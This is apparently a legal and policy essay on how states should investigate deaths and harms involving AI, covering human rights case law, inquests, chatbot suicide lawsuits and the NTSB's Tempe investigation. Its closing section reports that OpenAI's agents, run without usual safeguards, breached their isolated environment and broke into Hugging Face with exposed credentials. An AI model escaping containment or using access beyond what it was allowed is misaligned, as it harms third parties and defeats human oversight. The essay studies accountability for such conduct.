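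Some secrets deserve protection. An inquiry into a military targeting system could reveal how to evade it, and a transcript might contain instructions for making a weapon. A judge may also be poorly placed to assess what an enemy could learn from a seemingly harmless detail. But under the European Convention, a government cannot end an investigation simply by claiming secrecy. The barrister Adam Straw notes in *The Legal Basis of the Duty to Investigate (2)* that refusing to disclose evidence on grounds of secrecy or privilege may breach the duty to secure evidence.

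Straw gives the example of Anthony Grainger, whom British police shot dead. The inquest into his death could not consider relevant sensitive material, so the Home Secretary had to replace it with a public inquiry that could. Such an inquiry can examine secret evidence in closed sessions, with security-cleared lawyers to challenge the government's account. The same procedure would suit an incident involving an AI system used by an army or an intelligence agency. If the developer invokes national security, investigators should ask the government to confirm the claim, since the company may also have commercial reasons for making it.

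### Inferences from missing evidence

When a government withholds documents that only it has, the European Court of Human Rights may decide the facts against it. The Court explained this practice in *Varnava and Others v. Turkey* (2009), which concerned nine men who disappeared during Turkish military operations in Cyprus in 1974. If someone dies or disappears in an area under a state's exclusive control, and there is initial evidence that the state was involved, the government may have to explain what happened. If it does not disclose crucial documents or give a convincing explanation, the Court may draw strong inferences against it.

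*Carter v. Russia* (2021) concerned a Russian defector who died of polonium poisoning in the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights found that his two killers had acted as Russian state agents, because the Russian government had failed to rebut initial evidence of its involvement.

An investigator could reason about a company in a similar way, and some civil courts already do. Under American federal rules, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a jury may presume they were unfavourable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if a company fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

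The analogy is weaker in criminal cases. In *Varnava* the Court decided whether a state had broken a treaty, whereas a criminal court must presume the defendant innocent. Under *John Murray v. the United Kingdom* (1996), a court may draw inferences from a suspect's silence when the evidence clearly calls for an explanation, but it may not convict solely or mainly on that silence.

Any adverse inference should also be limited to what the missing record would have shown. If a developer refused to hand over its tests of conversations about suicide, an investigator could reasonably infer that the tests had revealed a problem. That inference would be evidence of what the company knew, but it would not prove that the model caused a particular death. If the company had deleted the records on schedule before anyone there heard of the death, an adverse inference would be unfair. An inference also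 does not reveal how the system failed, so an authority that can obtain the record should do so.

### Evidence in another country

*Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010) concerned Oxana Rantseva, a young Russian woman who fell to her death in Cyprus after police handed her over to the manager of the cabaret where she had worked. Cyprus never asked Russia to help it obtain statements from two women who had worked there with her. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must take the necessary and available steps to secure evidence, even when it is abroad, and that a state that receives a request must give whatever help it can within its powers. Russia had not breached its duty to help, because Cyprus had not asked.

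*Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019) concerned the murder of three members of a Turkish Cypriot family in government-controlled Cyprus. The suspects were in the Turkish-controlled north. Turkey returned Cyprus's extradition requests without a reply, and the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to cooperate. States must use the available channels for cooperation in good faith, but they do not have to succeed.

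These rulings help little when a model's developer is in a country outside the European Convention. If an American chatbot contributed to a suicide in Lyon, France would have to ask the United States for any evidence that French authorities could not obtain themselves. Both countries belong to the Convention on Cybercrime, so France could also request rapid preservation of the data. If the United States refused, France would probably have met its duty, provided it had asked promptly and pressed for an answer. The family could be left without an explanation even though no state had violated the European Convention.

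Some laws offer ways around this problem. An American statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets federal courts order people and companies in their districts to provide evidence for foreign proceedings, and both the French authorities and the family could apply for such an order. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let prosecutors order certain online services operating in the EU to produce user data, wherever they store it. These rules may not cover every chatbot, and they do not cover a developer's weights or internal messages. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to the model itself as a condition of selling it in Europe, but only for the purposes of the Act.

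Evidence from a Chinese developer would be harder to obtain. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. If a hospital in Lyon had downloaded a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, French investigators could still seize the weights and logs there, but they might never see the developer's training records.

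## The part of victims and the public

An investigation that shuts out the victim's family can violate the right to life even if investigators have every power they need. The European Court of Human Rights requires investigators to involve the next of kin as far as necessary to protect their legitimate interests, and separately requires enough public scrutiny to secure accountability. An investigation can meet one requirement without meeting the other, for example by showing the family a file that the public never sees, or by publishing a report that leaves the family's questions unanswered.

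### What states owe families

On 24 December 1990 security forces shot dead Musa Oğur, a night-watchman at a mine in south-east Turkey. In August 1991 an administrative council chaired by the provincial governor decided not to prosecute anyone. It did not send the decision to his mother's lawyer, and a higher court upheld it a month later on the papers alone. The family could not see the file. The lawyer received the decision only in February 1993, after writing to ask what had happened, and by then the mother had lost her chance to appeal. The European Court of Human Rights included these facts among its reasons for finding the investigation ineffective in *Case of Oğur v. Turkey* (1999).

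Keeping the file from the family also made flaws in the investigation harder to detect. The authorities knew the names of the soldiers who took part but had not questioned any of them. A lawyer who had read the file could have pointed this out while the soldiers still remembered the morning clearly.

*Slimani v. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2004) concerned Mohsen Sliti, who collapsed in a Marseille detention centre in May 1999 and died that afternoon. An inquest under an investigating judge began the same day. Sliti's partner asked for the autopsy and toxicology reports but did not get them. The judge never interviewed her, and nobody told her when the prosecutor closed the case two years later. When she asked for the inquiry to cover manslaughter, a court replied that she had no standing to request investigative measures.

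France argued that Sliti's partner could have gained access to the documents by lodging a criminal complaint and joining the case as a civil party. The judges unanimously rejected this, holding that the next of kin "should automatically be involved" once the authorities learn of a suspicious death. By then, France had changed its law. She first saw the documents when the government produced them in Strasbourg, and she used them to claim compensation from the interior minister.

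*Overview of international standards on victims' involvement during pre-trial investigations* (Leach, 2024) draws several requirements for involving the family from the case law. The authorities must tell relatives about significant developments and the outcome, and give adequate reasons. In *Rantsev*, the father of the young woman who died in Cyprus did not learn the inquest's findings until 15 months after the hearing. Relatives also need access to the file early enough to use it. In *Anık and Others v. Turkey* (2007), the Court found that a family could not effectively challenge a decision not to prosecute without knowing what the investigators had collected. In *McKerr v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the family was at a disadvantage because it could not read witness statements before the witnesses appeared at the inquest.

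In *Rantsev* the Court said that Cyprus should have told the father how to apply for legal aid. A state risks a violation if it leaves a family unable to follow a complex inquiry, though the ruling does not give families a right to a free lawyer after every death.

These rules would apply to a death involving an AI system whenever the state has to run the investigation itself. The file's contents would have to be inferred by analogy. Leach notes that access to expert reports may be especially important in some cases, and an AI case would usually be one of them. A summary of a chatbot's conversations would be a poor substitute for the transcript, the deployer's hidden instructions and the results of any replays. Few relatives could interpret these without help, so a state could reasonably extend legal aid to cover a technical expert, though no court has required this.

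Families have no veto over the investigation, as the rule on exhuming bodies against their wishes shows, and investigators need not take every step they request. If a family wanted a developer to retrain a model at a cost of millions, the authorities could refuse. The authorities should still consider such requests properly. In *Koseva v. Bulgaria* (2010), the Court approved of an investigation partly because the authorities had taken account of the applicant's requests and carried out an exhumation and a second autopsy.

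If the police need to keep evidence from a suspect, they may also withhold it from the family at first, and the state can make up for this by giving the family access later. Being excluded from the investigation does not excuse a family from using the national courts. In *Slimani*, the judges refused, by five votes to two, to decide whether France was responsible for Sliti's death itself, because his partner had not first brought a criminal complaint in France.

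### Who counts as the victim

The next-of-kin model fits best when the user of an AI system has died. According to Leach, the Court does not interpret "family" narrowly, and the term can include civil partners and wider relatives, especially those who have sought information or redress. But a chatbot transcript can contain things the dead person deliberately kept from those relatives, such as a teenager's messages about his sexuality or violence at home. The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, though national laws may. An investigator should therefore give the family what is relevant to the death, and may have good reason to withhold the rest. If a relative is a suspect, someone else should represent the dead person's interests.

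A bystander's relatives are also next of kin, but they need records about a stranger. In February 2026 a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 other people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The shooter had used ChatGPT, and the victims' families could not have found the shooter's conversations on their relatives' phones.

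A bystander's family may have a strong interest in reading another user's conversations with an AI system. A woman who sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No one can assess that defence without the gunman's conversations and the company's records of how it handled them. The family's legitimate interests should therefore extend to the other user's transcript, or at least the parts connected with the attack.

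The model fits a hacked company badly. Hugging Face had lawyers, engineers and its own logs, and did not need the protection that the Court gives a bereaved parent. It was an important witness, but its security was also a proper subject of inquiry, since the agents had used working credentials left exposed on the internet. Its customers, by contrast, could lose private data without having any logs, and their interests could conflict with the company's if its security had been weak. The GDPR requires a company to tell people directly about a data breach that is likely to put their rights at high risk, but this duty does not give them a part in the investigation.

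The next-of-kin model does not work when an AI system slightly harms a very large group. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies reviewed millions of private conversations without consent. An investigator could not consult millions of people individually, and few of them would have enough at stake to take part. A consumer organisation or data protection authority could represent them. *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024) offers some support for this, because the European Court of Human Rights let an association bring a climate complaint although its individual members did not qualify as victims. But the Court was deciding who could bring a case before it, so giving associations a right to join an AI investigation would go considerably further.

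### What the public may see

Public scrutiny protects people other than the family, including other users of the same system. It may also be the only practical way to involve a large group of people who each suffered a small loss. In *McKerr*, the Court found that independent police inquiries had received no public scrutiny because the authorities had published neither the reports nor extracts from them. In *Edwards*, about the killing in a Chelmsford prison cell, the inquiry published a 388-page report, but this did not make up for its closed hearings. The victim's parents could attend only on the three days when they gave evidence, and could not question other witnesses.

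The authorities may withhold material whose release would harm private individuals or other investigations. By analogy, an AI inquiry could withhold other users' personal details, descriptions of suicide methods, instructions for weapons and unpatched security flaws. It could also leave genuine trade secrets out of the public version. It would be much harder to justify withholding the substance of what a chatbot told the victim, or when the company's staff learned of the danger, because accountability depends on these facts.

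The case law does not say who should decide on redactions. The investigators should decide rather than the company, as they did in the METR inquiry, because they are not fully independent unless they control what they publish. The company could propose redactions and give a reason for each, and a court could settle disputes.

An American court took a similar approach in December 2026, although it applied domestic rules on access to court records rather than human rights law. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the government of British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, because OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not shown specific, compelling reasons for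 secrecy and press coverage had already made many of the messages public.

The judge allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, of tactical advice, guidance on making weapons or explosives, and some identifying details. She rejected OpenAI's arguments based on criminal investigations, Canadian provincial law and American law on electronic communications, and set 8 December for publication, according to Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026). The order covered complaints and legal briefs that quoted the conversations, so the plaintiffs' lawyers already had at least some of the messages, and the dispute was about what the public could read.

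### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. Her family found that she had been looking at posts about depression, self-harm and suicide, and her father, Ian Russell, wanted the inquest to examine what social media companies had shown her. In the six months before her death she had saved, shared or liked about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and about 2,100 of them were about those subjects. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions such as "10 depression pins you might like".

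Obtaining the data took years. At a preliminary hearing in 2020, the coroner's court heard that only Pinterest had cooperated fully. Instagram's owner had supplied heavily redacted material, Snapchat wanted an order from the American authorities, and Twitter was reluctant because of European data protection law. A coroner in England could order people to produce evidence, but could do little to enforce the order against a company in California.

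The inquest finally opened in September 2022. Executives from Pinterest and Meta, which owns Instagram, came to London, where the family's barrister questioned them in public. Pinterest's witness admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Meta's witness defended many of the posts as a way for people to express themselves, but accepted that some had broken the company's rules. The court played some of the videos Molly had seen, after the coroner warned how distressing they were.

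The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He did not record a conclusion of suicide. He found that the online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He then wrote to the companies and the government about preventing other deaths, and suggested considering separate platforms for adults and children.

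In most respects this is a good precedent for an inquiry into a chatbot death. The family took part fully, the public could follow the evidence, and the coroner could reach a conclusion about the content without explaining exactly how each recommendation algorithm worked. A coroner could likewise find that a chatbot's answers had contributed to a death even if nobody could explain why the model gave them. The weakness was that the family waited nearly five years, which left them relying on companies to keep the data and choose to hand it over.

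Parliament has since addressed part of that problem. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can obtain information for a coroner about a dead child's use of an online service, including how algorithms brought particular content to the child. To stop companies deleting the data first, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets Ofcom order online services to keep information about a child's activity, normally for a year, when a coroner notifies Ofcom of an investigation into the child's death. In February 2026 the government promised to make preservation automatic, after a campaign by Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools had died in 2022.

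These laws leave gaps for AI. They cover only children's data, so a coroner investigating an adult's suicide cannot use them. The Online Safety Act was also designed for search engines and services where users share content with one another, and some one-to-one chatbots fell outside it. In February 2026, the government promised to close that gap too.

### Records in the chatbot death cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which filled more than 3,000 printed pages. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* could quote the conversations in detail from the start because the parents had managed to open the phone and the conversations were still there.

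OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that the family's excerpts lacked context and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not judge whether the context changed the meaning of the excerpts. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family for a list of people at Adam's memorial service, along with photographs and eulogies. A defendant is entitled to look for other causes of a death, but a grieving family may find such requests hard to bear, which is another reason a state should not leave the fact-finding to a lawsuit.

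Other families have had less access. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in Florida in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the company had kept her from seeing his final messages by calling them confidential trade secrets. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it also means no court decides what happened.

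Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, never used ChatGPT. Her son killed her and himself in August 2025 after the chatbot had allegedly reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the company had refused to hand over the full history of his conversations. He had posted videos of some of them online, and without those videos the estate might have had very little to base a claim on.

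American privacy law makes these disputes harder. The Stored Communications Act generally bars online services from disclosing the contents of users' messages without consent. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the people administering a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf. That ruling helps the family of a dead user, but the family of someone the user killed would still need the consent of the killer's estate or a court to find another legal ground for disclosure.

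The litigation was still growing in late 2026. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued the company separately in the same week, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The state suits may reveal internal documents, but the states control the litigation and can settle it without asking bereaved families.

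In each of these deaths, what the family could learn at first depended on an unlocked phone, a public video or the company's goodwill. If the deaths had happened in a country bound by the European Convention, the families could have argued that the police had to secure the conversations and show the families the relevant parts. That argument would be strongest for a killing and weaker for a suicide at home, where a civil claim with real access to the records might be enough.

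### How often anyone investigates

The best available count comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,060 incidents submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public repository of harms and controversies involving AI. It found investigations in 357 incidents (33.68 per cent). Companies or other parties responsible for the harm made public statements in 51 per cent of incidents, and compensation appeared in only 6 per cent.

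The researchers first read through the incidents and developed ten categories of response from a sample of 200. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to identify the responses in all 1,060 incidents from summaries and linked articles. They checked its labels against human coding of 200 randomly chosen incidents, 20 for each category. The labels were correct 87 per cent of the time for the type of response and 79 per cent of the time for who was responsible for it. Because roughly one in eight labels for the type of response was wrong, "about a third" is a fairer description than a figure with two decimal places.

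Most of these investigations would not meet the standards of human rights law. The count includes journalism and companies' internal reviews as well as official inquiries. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, about a fifth of the total. News organisations investigated 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. Affected users took part in investigating only about one incident in a thousand. The study did not assess whether the official investigations were independent or thorough, or whether they gave victims access to the evidence.

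The figure also does not show that states breached a duty in the other two-thirds of cases. The repository includes matters such as biased photo filters and copyright disputes, which require no investigation under the right to life. It relies mainly on public sources, so it over-represents incidents that made the news and can miss confidential inquiries. A separate count of deaths and grave injuries would be more useful here, but the study does not provide one.

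Victims need their own access to the records. When Tesla was sued over a crash involving its automated driving system, it published vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. The logs may have been accurate, but a company that chooses what to publish can leave out evidence against it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Article 14 of the treaty requires states to ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI systems. States must ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected.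 Those people must have enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially influenced, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority.

Article 14 would give a family refused benefits because of a welfare agency's software a clearer right to information than anything in the European Convention on Human Rights. It would help less after a death, because it does not mention next of kin or require an investigation, and it requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do.

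The treaty also has a large gap for private companies. It covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, but each state can decide how far, if at all, to apply the treaty's measures to other private actors, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). A state could therefore join without giving the parents of a ChatGPT user who has died any new right against OpenAI. The treaty also exempts national security and defence.

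The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Once in force, it will bind only the states that have ratified it.

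## Safety investigation, inquest or criminal inquiry

After a plane crash, engineers investigating the cause and police investigating possible crimes need the same witnesses. A mechanic who admits that he left a bolt loose may prevent another crash but may also go to prison. Many countries therefore give the technical work to a body that carries out a safety-only investigation, which seeks causes to prevent recurrence and does not assign blame or liability. Witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from such a body. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, which people who want a permanent investigator for AI incidents often take as their model.

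Under human rights law, however, an effective investigation must be able to identify those responsible, a task that a safety body deliberately leaves to others. A state can meet this requirement by running more than one inquiry. In *McKerr*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that several authorities may share the fact-finding, the criminal investigation and the prosecution, provided that together they meet the requirements.

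### What each inquiry leaves out

A safety investigation would not be enough where the right to life requires a criminal-law response, for example after a killing by state agents or the kind of official recklessness found in *Öneryıldız*. In a case of ordinary negligence, a good safety report and an effective civil claim might together satisfy the duty, as long as the family can use the report's findings.

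A criminal inquiry has different gaps. Prosecutors choose a defendant and a charge, and the trial deals mainly with the defendant's conduct. A poor design or a lax regulator may have contributed to a death without anyone committing a crime. Suspects can refuse to answer questions, and a jury that acquits gives no reasons. A trial over a death involving an AI system could miss most of the explanation, because the death may result from many small decisions by people in different teams or companies.

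An inquest falls between a safety investigation and a criminal inquiry. Under the High Court's *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022), an English coroner's conclusion must not appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. But the coroner can attribute fault, and can find unlawful killing on the balance of probabilities. Families can also question witnesses, as Molly Russell's did.

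### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and made it independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, so it can criticise the department's regulators. The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents and lets it choose which road crashes to investigate. It can open an investigation without an invitation from the company involved or evidence of a crime.

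NTSB investigators can enter the scene, test vehicles and copy records. The agency can summon witnesses and demand documents, and can ask a federal court to enforce those demands.

The NTSB also relies heavily on the companies it investigates. It can make a company a "party" to an investigation if the company's staff or products were involved and the company can supply technical specialists. A manufacturer's engineers may then help decode a data recorder as part of a group led by an NTSB investigator. Parties may propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, or publish information from the investigation without permission.

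The NTSB enforced that last rule in 2018, after a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla published its own account of the crash during the investigation, and the NTSB removed the company as a party. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. The investigation continued, because the NTSB's legal powers did not depend on Tesla's consent. In the inquiry into OpenAI's agents, by contrast, OpenAI supplied the technical help and controlled the scope.

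The NTSB publishes its final report and much of the underlying evidence. It then makes safety recommendations. Nobody has to follow them, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it.

American law limits the use of these reports in court. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the board's investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". Federal law bars any part of such a report, including the board's conclusions on probable cause, from evidence in a civil claim for damages over the accident. Claimants can generally still use investigators' separate factual reports. The ban does not mention criminal trials. If the Attorney General decides that an intentional crime may have caused an accident, the FBI's investigation takes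 priority, but the NTSB can continue its own.

By European standards, this system is weakest in the role it gives families. The NTSB coordinates help for victims and their relatives after major transport disasters, but relatives with a claim for damages cannot be parties to its investigations. If a European country set up an NTSB-style body with the same rule, an inquest or a court would have to involve those relatives in the investigation instead.

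### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental automated driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

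The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could reduce the impact but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

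The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also found that her prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had done too little to counter this. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely used its recordings to check whether the remaining operator was following the rules.

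The investigators attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. They also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs. The NTSB made six recommendations, including that federal regulators require safety assessments from companies testing on public roads and that Arizona have experts review applications before granting testing permits.

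These findings show that a safety-only investigation can establish a lot about people's conduct. The NTSB identified the decisions that made the crash more likely and the organisations that took them, without deciding whether anyone had broken a legal duty.

The criminal case was much narrower. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Yavapai's prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case for a decision on Vasquez. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge her when the NTSB released more than 400 pages of evidence that November. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised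 probation.

Prosecutors had cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture. The decision may have been right, because a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime, and Herzberg's relatives had already settled with Uber. But in a country bound by the European Convention, a prosecutor who closed a case against a company before reading the safety report would risk missing evidence of what its managers knew. It would be safer to secure the evidence at once and delay the decision on charges, or to review that decision when the report came out.

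### Coroners and protected air accident records

English courts have worked out in more detail how a safety investigation can coexist with other inquiries. A helicopter accident in Norfolk killed four men in March 2014. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's aviation counterpart to the NTSB, published its report in October 2015. Before the inquests in January 2016, the coroner ordered the AAIB to disclose the cockpit voice and flight data recorder or a transcript. It refused, and she twice fined its chief inspector £100, according to the UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*.

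The Chicago Convention, an international agreement on civil aviation, protects witness statements, cockpit recordings and some other records of safety investigations. In 2016 the High Court held that a coroner could not order their disclosure. Only the High Court could do so, if it decided that the benefits outweighed the harm to the current investigation and future ones. Mr Justice Singh added that there was no public interest in "unnecessary duplication of investigations or inquiries".

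The Lord Chief Justice agreed. He said a coroner should not investigate the same matters again, but should treat the AAIB's findings as the evidence of the cause, unless there was credible evidence that its investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". The UK Inquest Law Blog argues that the same approach would apply to findings by other independent expert bodies, but not to a report that a hospital commissions about its own patient's death. By the same reasoning, an English coroner could rely on an independent AI investigator's technical findings, but should not treat a developer's report on its own model the same way.

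The same judges also heard a case about the Shoreham Airshow, where a vintage jet crashed onto a road in August 2015 and killed eleven men. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived, and the police wanted the AAIB's records for their criminal investigation. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the High Court refused to release what Hill had told the AAIB. The judges said disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on future witnesses. They also said it would be unfair, because the AAIB can compel people to answer and has no clear practice of cautioning them first. The police could interview Hill themselves, and had apparently already done so.

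The judges ordered the AAIB to release film from cameras in the cockpit. The film recorded the flight as it happened, and the cameras were there for private and commercial reasons, so the judges did not think disclosure would deter other pilots from installing them. They refused to order the release of reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition.

The AAIB published its main report in March 2017, without waiting for the criminal case to end. A jury acquitted Hill of manslaughter in 2019. The coroner then sought the film and expert evidence from the trial, after a doctor friend of Hill's suggested that a lack of oxygen to the brain might have impaired him. The High Court refused her request in 2022, although three of the bereaved families supported it. According to 1 Crown Office Row's *High Court ruling on Shoreham air crash* (2022), the judges saw no public interest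 in her reinvestigating what the AAIB had already considered. In December 2022 she concluded that Hill had unlawfully killed the eleven men.

These proceedings dealt with different questions, and their different standards of proof help to explain how an acquittal and a finding of unlawful killing could both stand. But the families waited more than seven years for the inquests to end, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of reasonable speed. Disputes over access caused part of the delay, and a clearer agreement between the authorities might have shortened those disputes.

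After an AI incident, it would be useful to treat what witnesses say differently from what machines record. Police and safety investigators could each receive a copy of the logs, transcripts and model version at the start. The safety investigators could then promise employees that their interviews would not go to the police, who would interview the same people separately under the usual safeguards. Employees could speak more candidly, and prosecutors would still have the most important evidence. Transcripts of an agent's work would need less protection than cockpit recordings, which capture pilots' private conversations, because they usually contain nothing similar. Chatbot transcripts, however, contain users' private conversations.

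English law also lets families make more use of a safety report than American law does. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that an AAIB report was admissible in a civil claim. One judge noted evidence that most potential claims from civil aviation accidents settle on the basis of these reports. Where the state relies on a civil remedy to meet its duty, the English rule is the better model for AI, because a family could hardly afford to repeat the investigators' technical work.

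### British inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain has legislated for safety-only investigations of one kind of AI system. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, and it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". They may also investigate near misses, which are incidents that only had the potential to cause damage.

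The inspectors' powers go well beyond those of the researchers at OpenAI. An inspector can demand information, order people not to alter evidence, search premises, operate computers there and seize equipment. A search normally requires a warrant, except where waiting for one would undermine the investigation. Anyone who obstructs an inspector or knowingly gives false information could face up to two years in prison. Inspectors can also require the police to let them interview a suspect first.

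Inspectors may report findings from which readers could infer blame, but may not express an opinion on it. The Act leaves ministers to decide in later regulations when inspectors may share evidence, whether courts may admit their reports and whether interested people may comment on drafts. Those rules will largely determine whether bereaved families can use the results.

Other authorities would deal with punishment. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that the British government published in December 2025, described a separate regulator that could fine a self-driving company or suspend its vehicles' authorisation. Courts could impose criminal penalties on companies that concealed or falsified safety information and imprison senior managers who consented to it. The penalties would be heavier if the information would have revealed a danger that later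 killed or seriously injured someone.

The part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* on inspectors does not appear to be in force. It did not take effect when the Act became law, and the changes that took effect in 2026 concerned other matters. The January changes mainly extended existing offences to vehicle software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Digital Policy Alert also lists changes in May, mostly about permits for automated passenger services. Until the government brings the inspectors' powers into force, the police and the coroner would investigate a death.

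The Act also covers only vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves. A prototype with a safety driver, like the car in Tempe, might therefore fall outside the inspectors' remit, and a chatbot or a hospital's triage software certainly would.

### Tracing responsibility when nobody gave the order

No one at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, experts objected to the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a goal that people had set, though in ways nobody had anticipated. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

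Even if that explanation is correct, it does not settle who was responsible. If a car's brakes failed, an investigator would still ask who designed them, who last inspected them and whether anyone had ignored a warning. A model cannot owe a legal duty or stand trial, so investigators have to identify the people who built it, gave it access to other systems and were supposed to supervise it.

Investigators can ask who made each decision that allowed the harm to happen, what that person knew at the time, what safer choice was available and whether it would have prevented the harm. The NTSB's findings on Tempe are an example of what such questions can establish, and OpenAI's own account provides material for a similar analysis.

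| Decision | Uber's car in Tempe | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design or training | The software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access |
| Conditions of the test | On a public road, with Volvo's collision warning and braking switched off | Without the usual safeguards, on tasks that were often impossible |
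| Supervision | One operator, whose conduct Uber rarely checked | Staff saw an alert in June but did not stop the run |
| Public oversight | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process | The outside researchers had no mandate to examine it |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, as Uber had. An investigator would therefore have to ask whether each company had made up for the missing protection. Uber relied on a single operator, and OpenAI on an isolated environment that its agents had breached before the attack.

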